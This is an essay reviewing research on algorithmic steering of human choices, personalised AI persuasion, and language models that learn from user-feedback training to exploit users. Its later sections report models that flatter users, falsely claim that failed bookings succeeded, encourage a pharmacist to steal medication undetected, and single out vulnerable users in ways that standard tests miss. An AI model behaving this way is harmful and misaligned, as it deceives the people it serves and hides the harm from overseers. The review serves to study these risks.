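The researchers first trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, to imitate people. They used data from 484 people who had played the game without an adversary. At each turn, the network took in the player's last choice and its result, updated its internal state and produced a probability for the next choice. Dezfouli and colleagues report in their supplement that the network had only ten units. An earlier paper, *Models that learn how humans learn*, had found that such networks predict people's choices more accurately than conventional models of learning, without anyone specifying the learning process by hand.

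They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, the adversary, against it. The adversary earned a point whenever the simulated player chose the target. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on volunteers, so the predictive model took their place.

Finally, the researchers tried the adversary on 157 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The imitating network now followed the real player's choices instead of making its own, and the adversary used the network's internal state to place the next rewards. Participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated players. All the adversary's information about each person came from a few minutes of play, and it had no data on their age, personality or opinions.

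The adversary works mainly by timing the rewards. Players see only the result of the square they pick, so a reward on the other square goes unnoticed. The adversary puts rewards on the target when the player is likely to choose it, and uses up the other square's rewards when the player is unlikely to choose that one. In one simulated game, it began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player had settled there, it rewarded only some of those choices, which kept the player there and saved rewards for later. When the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated player tended to return to the target after trying the other square and finding nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square on the next turn, when the player had just left it.

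These tactics depend on an accurate model of the player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard mathematical model of a learner who keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and tends to choose the option with the higher estimate. This adversary got simulated Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the rate was only 58.1% when it was used against the network trained on people. The adversary trained on people got simulated Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

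### More errors, more profit or a fair split

The method also works on tasks without rewards. In the second experiment, participants had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, which appeared in 90% of 350 trials, and hold back when they saw another. The adversary could change only the order of the trials. It received no information about individual participants, including how they were doing, so it used the same general strategy on everyone. The effect was modest, with the 139 participants making an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the "hold back" trials towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out because a cluster would have put participants on their guard.

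The third experiment was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, an investor received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues had first trained a network to imitate investors, using data from 232 people whose trustee repaid at random. Those people generally invested more after a generous repayment, which gives a selfish trustee a reason to be generous for a while.

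In a repeated investment game, an AI adversary playing the trustee was trained to maximise its own earnings. It learned to make high repayments early, cut them sharply once people were investing, and return nothing in the last round. If an investor sent very little in an early round, the adversary might return as much as 75% to encourage a larger investment. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

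The researchers trained another adversary on the same network that imitates people, changing only the reward, which now depended on how equal the two players' total earnings were at the end. This adversary also encouraged people to invest more, because very small investments leave the investor ahead whatever the trustee does. When an investor sent 10 units, the adversary returned about 30% of the tripled sum, which left each player with about 20. Across 155 people, the gap in earnings was smaller than with either the random or the selfish trustee.

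### The Choice Engineering Competition

The game with two squares came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein had announced the year before in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). They invited researchers to design reward schedules for 100 choices, with 25 rewards for each option. Competitors could fix every reward in advance, which allows about 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules, or submit a program that adapted to the player's choices. They could base their designs on a mathematical model of choice, which the organisers called choice engineering, or on psychological rules of thumb, known as choice architecture.

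Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein had tested some reward schedules on a simulated Q-learner. A simple rule, putting all the target's rewards first and all the others last, led it to choose the target 55% of the time. The best fixed schedule they could calculate reached 64%, and an adaptive one reached 70%. But sophisticated schedules designed for a different model of choice did worse than the simple rule, reaching 53% and 52%.

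The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people through Mechanical Turk and published the results in 2025. The overall winner was an adaptive program based on a single psychological idea, that people are drawn to patterns. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. The program first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, so the player keeps discovering a new rule. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only when the player commits to the target again. The program assigns the other option's rewards when the player seems committed to the target, or at the end.

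The program's two almost identical versions led players to choose the target 69.8% of the time on average. Both did significantly better than the best fixed schedule, by about five percentage points, which puts that schedule at about 65%. The idea for the program came from watching colleagues try earlier designs. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the winning team's account, these colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic.

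The team had also entered a fixed schedule based on intuition. It put the target's rewards early and many of the other rewards just after a target reward, when people rarely switch. This schedule reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the best fixed entry.

In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, instead conclude that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the best schedule, based on CATIE, significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. CATIE is a model that combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating the last choice. The organisers' conclusion most likely concerns the fixed schedules, since the pattern-based program beat every fixed entry. Even among fixed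 schedules, mathematical design had only a small advantage over good intuitive design.

The adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues also reached 70% in the same game, so a rule that a person could explain in a minute did about as well as reinforcement learning against a model of human choice. A schedule that was the same for everyone raised target choices from 50% to about 65%, and adapting to the individual player added about five points more. This suggests that most of the effect came from knowing about people in general, though the comparison is loose because the fixed and adaptive programs used different ideas.

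Following the pattern slightly reduced players' rewards. Under the winning program, those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. The more a player favoured either side, the less they tended to earn. As a group, the players earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random.

### Changing the explanation

A system can also steer people by changing the reasons it gives them. It has the most freedom to do this in conversation, but the effect also appears when it only displays a recommendation and a chart. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested this in four tasks, where participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased and whether a text was toxic. For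 each case, they saw an AI recommendation and an explanation showing how much each feature, such as age or a particular word, had supposedly contributed to it.

Li and Yin collected decisions from 42 to 80 people per task and trained a small neural network to predict them from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. The network was right 65% to 79% of the time. They then chose the decision they wanted and searched for the explanation most likely to produce it, according to the network. The recommendation stayed the same, and the new explanation still had to support it overall. But the search started from random numbers and did not use the AI system that had made the recommendation, so the new explanation no longer described how that system worked.

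In one version, the researchers tried to make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, for example, they wanted participants to answer "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. In the reoffending task, they wanted "will reoffend" for Black defendants and "will not" for white ones. In three of the four tasks, participants' errors were significantly more unequal between groups than those of people who saw standard explanations, on at least one of two measures. In the toxicity task, the difference was only marginally significant.

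The same technique could also improve decisions. When Li and Yin used it to steer people toward the answer that best combined independent human judgment with the AI's prediction, accuracy rose significantly in every task except toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. This suggests that they noticed nothing unusual, although each participant saw only one kind of explanation and so couldn't compare the two. The network predicted how people in general would react to a given case and explanation. This was enough to change decisions, even though the network had no information about individual participants.

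### Looking for steering in the records

If users cannot notice that they are being steered, an auditor might find it in records of their behaviour. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues proposed a way to do this. They fitted recurrent networks with only four hidden units to people's choices in the game with two options and in the task of pressing or holding back. They then looked for each network's fixed points, the states it settles into if the same event keeps happening, such as choosing an option and getting no reward.

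The fixed point for an unrewarded choice was −0.24 under ordinary schedules and +1.11 under adversarial ones, on a log-odds scale where zero means indifference. In probabilities, this is a shift from 44% to 75%. The adversary had therefore changed where people's preferences settled without reward, as well as influencing individual choices. George and colleagues suggest that an auditor could fit such a network to each user's records and flag anyone whose fixed point lies outside the normal range.

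An auditor would need detailed logs of choices and rewards, which the company under investigation usually holds. The auditor would also need to know how people behave without steering, which is easy to establish in a laboratory but hard on a platform that has always used recommendations. A fixed point can also move without steering, for instance because one option has become better.

The method also predicts who is easiest to steer. People whose fixed point was lower before any manipulation tended to be more susceptible later (a correlation of −0.60), and the 36% who resisted had started out close to indifferent. Part of this correlation may be automatic if susceptibility means movement from the starting point, since people who start lower have more room to rise. If the prediction holds up, it could help an auditor protect vulnerable users or help a company with the same logs select them.

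### From laboratory games to ordinary life

The largest effects come from games in which people make the same choice 100 times in a row, which gives the program many chances to learn about the player and correct its mistakes. Watching short videos resembles such a game, since the app gets a new response every few seconds. Choosing a mortgage is different because a lender may see only one decision from each customer.

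The programs also controlled every reward, and players never found out what the other option would have given them. Hiding rewards works only when people cannot find this out. Outside the laboratory, a customer can often compare offers or ask a friend who chose differently what happened. But a company does not have to make its options equally rewarding. It can give the option it wants people to choose a real advantage, such as a discount or a free trial, and may get a larger effect than the laboratory rules allowed.

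Participants had little reason to be careful. They received 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward, so following the winning program's pattern cost them about three cents. People might explore more with their savings at stake, but these experiments did not vary the payments.

A model trained on ordinary behaviour may also fail when a system pushes people into situations that were rare in its data. Dezfouli and colleagues used small networks to imitate people, partly to limit this problem. Even so, their adversary did somewhat worse against people than in simulation, perhaps because the test participants came from a different group. The problem is probably greater in daily life, where people's moods, needs and alternatives change for reasons the system cannot observe.

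Attempts to influence everyday behaviour have often had much weaker effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect of 1.16 standard deviations for their own program, and cite a meta-analysis of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) that found an average effect of 0.04 after correcting for the tendency to publish successes. But a typical nudge, such as a preselected option on a form, is the same for everyone and does not adapt, so these weak results are poor evidence of what a system could do with thousands of responses from one person.

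## Whether knowing the person makes AI more persuasive

Personal data made language models only slightly more persuasive in the largest test of its effect, even though a model can write a separate argument for every reader at almost no cost. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues.

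Participants first rated their agreement with statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The AI then argued for a position the researchers had chosen. After the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, participants rated the same statements again. The average version of the AI moved opinions 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation.

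In some of these conversations, the AI also had information about the participant. The simplest method added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the prompt. Two more elaborate methods added nine facts, including age, education, party, trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to the person. One of these methods fine-tuned models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which included this personal data. The other used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted shift, sometimes using the personal data.

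Across all three methods, personal information added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Several other changes to the system made a much larger difference:

| Change to the system | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Information about the individual | 0.43 |
| Reward model picks the replies of commercial models | 0.63 |
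| Instruction to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Reward model picks the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.60 |

The reward model also predicts how people will respond, but mainly people in general. It learned from 56,283 conversations which replies tend to work at a given point in a discussion. Using it made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive, and details about the individual added little more. Two of the eight persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested also fit the argument to the listener. One ties the position to the audience's moral values, and the other draws out the person's own views before arguing. Both did significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

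Supplying a large number of facts worked best. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but many of the claims were wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Using the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from open models by 2.2 points. The 500 conversations that the researchers identified as likely to be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, and 29.7% of the claims in them were inaccurate. The false claims were probably a by-product and not a cause of the persuasion, because telling one model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

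These results weaken the case for protecting people by limiting personal data. Removing every personal detail from these conversations would have left about 95% of the persuasive effect in place. A company that already stores the data may still want the other 5%, since adding a profile to a prompt costs almost nothing.

The figure of 0.43 also measures only the benefit of having information about a person in advance, not the whole benefit of knowing them. An AI without a profile still learns about people as they talk, and after several turns most participants have probably told it what they think and why.

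### Studies with larger effects

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which supporters of personalization often cite, reports seven experiments with 1,788 participants in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", and did the same for other traits. The 120 participants compared the advertisements in each pair and took a personality test. Among people who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion, the preference for the extravert's version was 0.40 standard deviations stronger. In a repeat with 471 people, the figure was 0.29. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities did not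 significantly weaken the effect.

These are ratings of advertisements, and the evidence on what people would do is weaker. When 192 participants each judged four iPhone advertisements in turn, those one standard deviation higher in extraversion said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the advertisement aimed at extraverts. Matz and colleagues then preregistered a stricter test, in which 320 people each saw only one iPhone advertisement. Participants still rated an advertisement as more effective when it matched their personality, but the effect on the price they would pay fell almost to zero and was not significant. A similar test of climate speeches had the same outcome.

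Most of these experiments also compared a message that suited the participant with one that suited somebody else. This comparison shows that people respond to the match, but it exaggerates what a company would gain, because the company would realistically use a good general advertisement instead. In politics, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* similarly reports that readers rated real Facebook advertisements as more persuasive the more closely they matched the readers' level of openness. A higher rating does not show that an advertisement changed a reader's political opinion.

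The best-known figure in this field comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which participants debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received sociodemographic information about the participant. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, the personalized AI was more persuasive 64.4% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812).

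That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. GPT-4 without personal information raised the odds by 21.9% over the human opponents, but this difference could easily be chance. Personalization alone raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7% (1.812 ÷ 1.219). The original paper reported this effect as statistically significant (P = 0.04), but an *Author Correction* in September 2026 changed the value to P = 0.07 because the calculation had used the wrong reference group. The confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. Human debaters who received the personal information did no better than those who did not.

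Other research nevertheless cites the 81.2% as the effect of personalization. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) does so and, because of this supposed consensus, personalizes the texts from every AI model it compares, so its experiment cannot measure whether personalization had any effect.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured behaviour with a small amount of real money. Participants saw six short social-media posts for cancer charities and could keep ten cents or divide it among the charities. Some posts suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, others suited a very different person, and the rest were generic. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half.

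In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalized posts received no more money than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts received less. In the second, with 642 participants, a personalized post received 13.7% of the money on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a falsely personalized one, a gain of about a quarter of a cent. Better tailoring by the AI is unlikely to explain the gain, because Caffier and colleagues used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments. However, they changed the human writers. Those in the first experiment had academic training in behavioural science and wrote for assigned audiences, while those in the second wrote for people like themselves and could win a bonus.

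In both experiments, participants rated GPT-4.5's personalized and generic posts as about equally persuasive, but rated posts that suited someone else as less persuasive. This penalty for a wrong profile matters in practice because systems that infer attributes from chats make many mistakes.

### Advice, trust and reliance

People who ask an assistant for advice may not have a firm opinion. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) created this situation with a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and 407 participants decided whether to approve the budget. They then talked to an assistant, based on GPT-5.4, that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

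The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but for some participants it explained them through analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualization. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used praise and emojis. The neutral assistant without analogies reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only contextualization or only warmth made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither.

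One possible reason is that the analogies made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of contextualization and warmth were no longer significant, though their interaction remained so. Neither contextualization nor warmth detectably changed people's decisions. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, so the assistant could influence people without having any information about them.

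Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a large effect in an investment decision. They asked 240 people with stock-market experience to rank three anonymized pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Real market data supported more than one reasonable order. Each person then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. After the discussion, participants ranked the companies again.

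The AI always had the participant's first ranking and the reasons for it. With half of the participants, it also tied every reply to something in their lives, such as their job, age, income or household, and to their personal values. The evidence, the recommended ranking and the order of the arguments were the same for both groups. Of the people who received this tailoring, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Their rankings also moved closer to the AI's. Adapting the AI's way of talking to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

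Participants did not rate the tailored AI as more trustworthy, intelligent, likeable or correct. They did notice the tailoring and reported that the AI had influenced them more (5.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46), but this awareness did not stop the influence. A company that monitored only user satisfaction and trust would have missed the effect.

However, tailoring made no difference when participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company. In both groups, their preference for the AI's top company over its bottom one grew by between 27 and 28 points. Tailoring may therefore have changed how people ranked companies they considered nearly equal, without changing how much they wanted to buy the shares.

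### Five days of personal advice

In all of these experiments, people interacted with the AI only briefly. The Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice compared three chatbots over five days and 4,960 conversations: one used a survey profile, one remembered earlier sessions and one did neither. Akbulut and colleagues found that most changes came with repeated use. Participants came to feel closer to the chatbot and to consider it more competent and useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups, even though people in the two personalized groups clearly noticed the tailoring.

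Personalization made people less willing to take advice at first. After the first session, participants with a personalized chatbot scored 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations lower on accepting and acting on its suggestions than those with an unpersonalized one. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too early may feel intrusive. That cannot fully explain the lower score in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Its instructions also differed from the unpersonalized chatbot's, and their wording may have put people off. Willingness to take advice rose in all groups over the following days, fastest in the survey group, which made up much of the difference.

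At the end of the trial, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether participants relied on the AI too much. Participants had to think of alternative uses for a household item, and the AI suggested some that were possible and some that were impossible. Personalization did not lead people to accept more of the impossible suggestions. Participants whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the possible ones, about half a suggestion more on average, but this analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests.

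Memory may also have led people to disclose more. Participants in all groups revealed more about themselves as the days passed, but the number of personal details rose about 60% faster with the chatbot that remembered them. Participants who used that chatbot did not report more intimate conversations than the other groups did. The faster rise is also an exploratory result, and the average difference in disclosure over the whole trial was not quite significant. If the result holds up, personalization could matter less for how persuasive one conversation is than for how much the system learns for the next.

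### Why the results conflict

Chance explains some of the disagreement. Rahman and colleagues had enough participants to reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 standard deviations or more, and small studies that find a significant effect often overestimate it. The confidence interval from the GPT-4 debates includes both no effect and a doubling of the odds. Only Hackenburg and colleagues tested enough people to measure a small effect precisely, but their study was about political opinions. Differences in study design also matter. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) compared AI with human persuaders in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* and found that features of the studies' design together explained about 82% of the variation between results.

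The flood-barrier and investment experiments both used GPT-5.4, though with different settings, yet personal context reduced persuasion in one and increased it in the other. Better models are therefore not the main explanation for the mixed results.

A more promising explanation is that the studies used different facts about people, though the larger study weakens it. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from fitting political messages to demographics. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that fitting an argument to a person's age or gender won't make it more convincing unless the person cares about that trait, and that personality or moral values should work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accepted that their result might be a lower bound, since they had tried only one model and one way of prompting it. But in the larger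 study the models received participants' own reasons for their opinions, which should be more useful than demographics, and the benefit was still less than a point.

The relevance of a personal fact to the decision may matter more. A 60-year-old with a modest income has good reason to weigh an investment's risks differently from a 30-year-old with a high one, but someone's hobby has no bearing on whether a flood barrier needs a larger budget. This would explain why context helped in one experiment and hurt in the other, but nobody has varied relevance while keeping everything else the same. Rahman and colleagues also supplied life circumstances and values together, so it is unclear which changed people's rankings.

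The answer depends on which outcome a study measures, though not in a consistent direction. When each person saw only one iPhone advertisement, matching improved its ratings but had no significant effect on the price people said they would pay. In the flood-barrier experiment, context changed confidence but not decisions. With the investments, it changed rankings but not trust in the AI or how likely people said they were to buy. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) points to similar results from conversations about charitable giving, where changes in an AI's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations. A positive result on one measure is therefore weak evidence about another, and the differences cannot be explained just by attitudes being easier to change than behaviour.

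A profile could also add little in conversation because an AI can ask people about themselves, whereas an advertisement has to rely on what the advertiser already knows. But that would not explain why Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from profiles in one-way messages. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which neither customized messages nor long conversations did better than a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues did find conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, but they too found little benefit from customization.

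Some studies that appear to show that personalization makes AI more persuasive lack a proper comparison. Yazan and colleagues cite a project by Lin and co-workers on political persuasion. In its first three experiments, every participant received personalized answers, and a later analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. The fourth experiment included a group without personalized answers, and personalization made no significant difference. In a well-known study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. All the conversations were personalized, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from personalization.

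For political issues, the simplest explanation is that a good argument works on nearly everyone, so knowing the individual adds little. A new fact about hospital waiting times, for example, supports the same policy whoever hears it, and most people have not heard it before. The order of the effects in the *Science* study fits this explanation well. The investment experiment fits it less well, because the AI there already had a complete argument and still became more influential when it added personal context. This difference is plausible because an investment choice can have several reasonable answers, and the best one depends partly on who is choosing.

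### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies tested an assistant with months of memory. The longest lasted five days, and its chatbots had instructions to use what people had told them, not to guess at anything further. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may have told it about debts, illnesses and arguments at home. The experiments on demographics and party membership provide little evidence about what a system could do with such information.

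Nobody has fitted a persuasive language model to one person's past reactions either. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from conversations with thousands of different people. The personal data described participants and their opinions, but not which arguments had worked on them before. An assistant's history with a user can contain that information, including which suggestions the user followed or rejected and what wording ended a disagreement. The closest evidence comes from the games with two squares, where adapting to each player seemed to help a little, but it is unclear whether adapting arguments to each person would have a similar effect.

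The largest gap in the evidence concerns private decisions, such as whether to leave a partner, accept a job or take out a loan. These depend on each person's circumstances, so personal knowledge would probably help a persuader most here. The investment experiment comes closest, but participants ranked companies without risking their own money. Participants in the DeepMind study discussed their real relationships, but the chatbot was not trying to push them towards a particular choice. The researchers also measured how willing participants were to follow the advice, not what they did afterwards.

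## How models learn to exploit users without being told to

The adversary in the game with two squares steered people because its designers rewarded it for doing so. A developer can unintentionally get a similar result by training an assistant on its users' approval. An assistant can earn a thumbs-up by solving the user's problem, or sometimes by flattering the user or hiding a failure. Reinforcement learning makes whatever behavior earned a high score more likely, and the score doesn't show how the assistant earned it.

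The system can get higher ratings if it can tell users apart. Suppose 98% of users rate honest advice at 8 out of 10 and encouragement of a bad habit at 3, and the other 2% do the reverse. Honest advice for everyone gets an average rating of 7.9, and encouragement for everyone gets 3.1. A system that encourages only the 2% gets 8.0. The extra 0.1 over honest advice for everyone is the gain from personalizing, *G*, measured in approval. It is tiny here, but training adjusts each reply to its context, so the system can change how it treats the 2% without losing approval from anyone else. A developer who watched only the average rating would see a slight improvement.

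### Four simulated services

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training would teach a model such strategies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to reply more like the first group and less like the second. The updated model then held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

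In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling or violent anger and rated replies highly when they supported the behavior. The model learned to encourage the behavior and sometimes added practical advice. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for more. The trained model praised the plan and recommended watching the inventory so that nobody would notice.

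In the booking setting, the reservation software always returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave low ratings when the assistant admitted the problem. The assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded, to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or to raise doubts about the trip, for example because of the weather in New York.

Other users asked whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. In the political setting, the model learned to infer users' opinions from their questions and agree strongly, however extreme the opinion. It already agreed with users a good deal before training.

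Every simulated user in these first experiments rewarded bad behaviour, so it is not very surprising that the model learned it. It is more notable that harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, because the method only samples the model's own replies at random and the original model almost never behaved this way outside the setting about risky actions.

### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues then mixed two kinds of users in the therapy setting. The model received a short profile of each user as its memory of that person. Some profiles implied that the user was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and these vulnerable users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful behaviour. The other profiles implied that the user was independent, and these users rewarded sound advice.

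Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to advise the others properly. The researchers illustrated this by giving the trained model two cases that differed only in the user's character traits, and it treated the two users differently. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of vulnerable users shrank.

A profile describing someone as gullible practically labels the victim, so Williams and colleagues ran further versions without that label, in which half the users were vulnerable. In one, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original profiles, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another, users had no profiles and both kinds opened with identical messages, so only their later replies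 could distinguish them. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

So the model needs only a detail that correlates with high ratings for bad advice, not a concept of vulnerability. An assistant with months of chat history has many such details. The follow-up tests used equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable users, so they do not show whether a model would learn to use a faint cue when only 2% of users are vulnerable.

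The researchers also had a model trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when it included a plan to deceive them. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but an inspector who relied on it here would have found mostly stated good intentions.

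### Why tests and fixes fell short

Standard tests barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues used one test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, which check whether a model's answers or feedback shift when the user states an opinion. Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the differences disappeared when 2% of the users in training were vulnerable.

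The tests missed the behaviour because they did not include the cue that triggers it. Security researchers call a hidden response to a particular cue a backdoor. Usually an attacker plants it, but here ordinary training created one. Testing on a representative sample of users would not help much if the test reported only an average, because harmful advice to every vulnerable user would raise the overall rate by only two percentage points.

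One of the two fixes the researchers tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. But the model did better on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

Williams and colleagues also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead. The filter often missed this, although its instructions explained that users could not see booking errors and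 that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the model still learned blatantly harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that got through.

The study shows that this kind of targeting can arise, but it provides little evidence about how often it does. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training on longer ones was unstable. Llama-3-8B is also very small by late-2026 standards. Increasing model size alone probably does not prevent these behaviours, since Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed them.

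### When the model cannot tell users apart

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether hiding the cues a system could use to target people protects them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to support simulated users emotionally, and rewarded it according to the user's mood at the end of the conversation. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from zero to 50% and did not tell the model which users these were.

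They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of these posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left the figure at 34% to 36%. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points.

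The rate of undeserved reassurance rose by 11 points for posters who had asked the model to be honest and tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who had not. The model was still about as good at distinguishing posters who were at fault from those who were not, but it had become more likely to reassure both.

In another version, the model could see each user's goal during training. It reassured at least 96% of those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. Hiding the goal prevented this targeting but did not remove the incentive, and it spread a smaller harm across a much larger group. This is a trade-off for any rule that restricts personal data, though a rise of 13 points for everyone may well be better than near-certain flattery for the people most likely to act on it.

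When Zhang and colleagues replaced the mood score with a general quality rating of the whole dialogue, about three-quarters of the effect on people who asked for honesty remained. The rating model had access to users' reactions, so users' hidden preference probably still influenced the score. As in the earlier study, standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the change. The experiments used simulated users and mainly one small model. Five of six similar models released by other groups also gave more undeserved reassurance than the models they started from, but they differed from those models in several other ways.

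### Feedback from real users

Exploiting users means predicting how they will respond and using that prediction to gain at their expense. An assistant that flatters everyone gives bad advice, but it isn't exploiting users in this sense. The trained therapy chatbot did exploit users in simulation, where it gained approval by harming those whose profiles indicated that they would reward it. Most evidence from real users is about agreement rather than exploitation.

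The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

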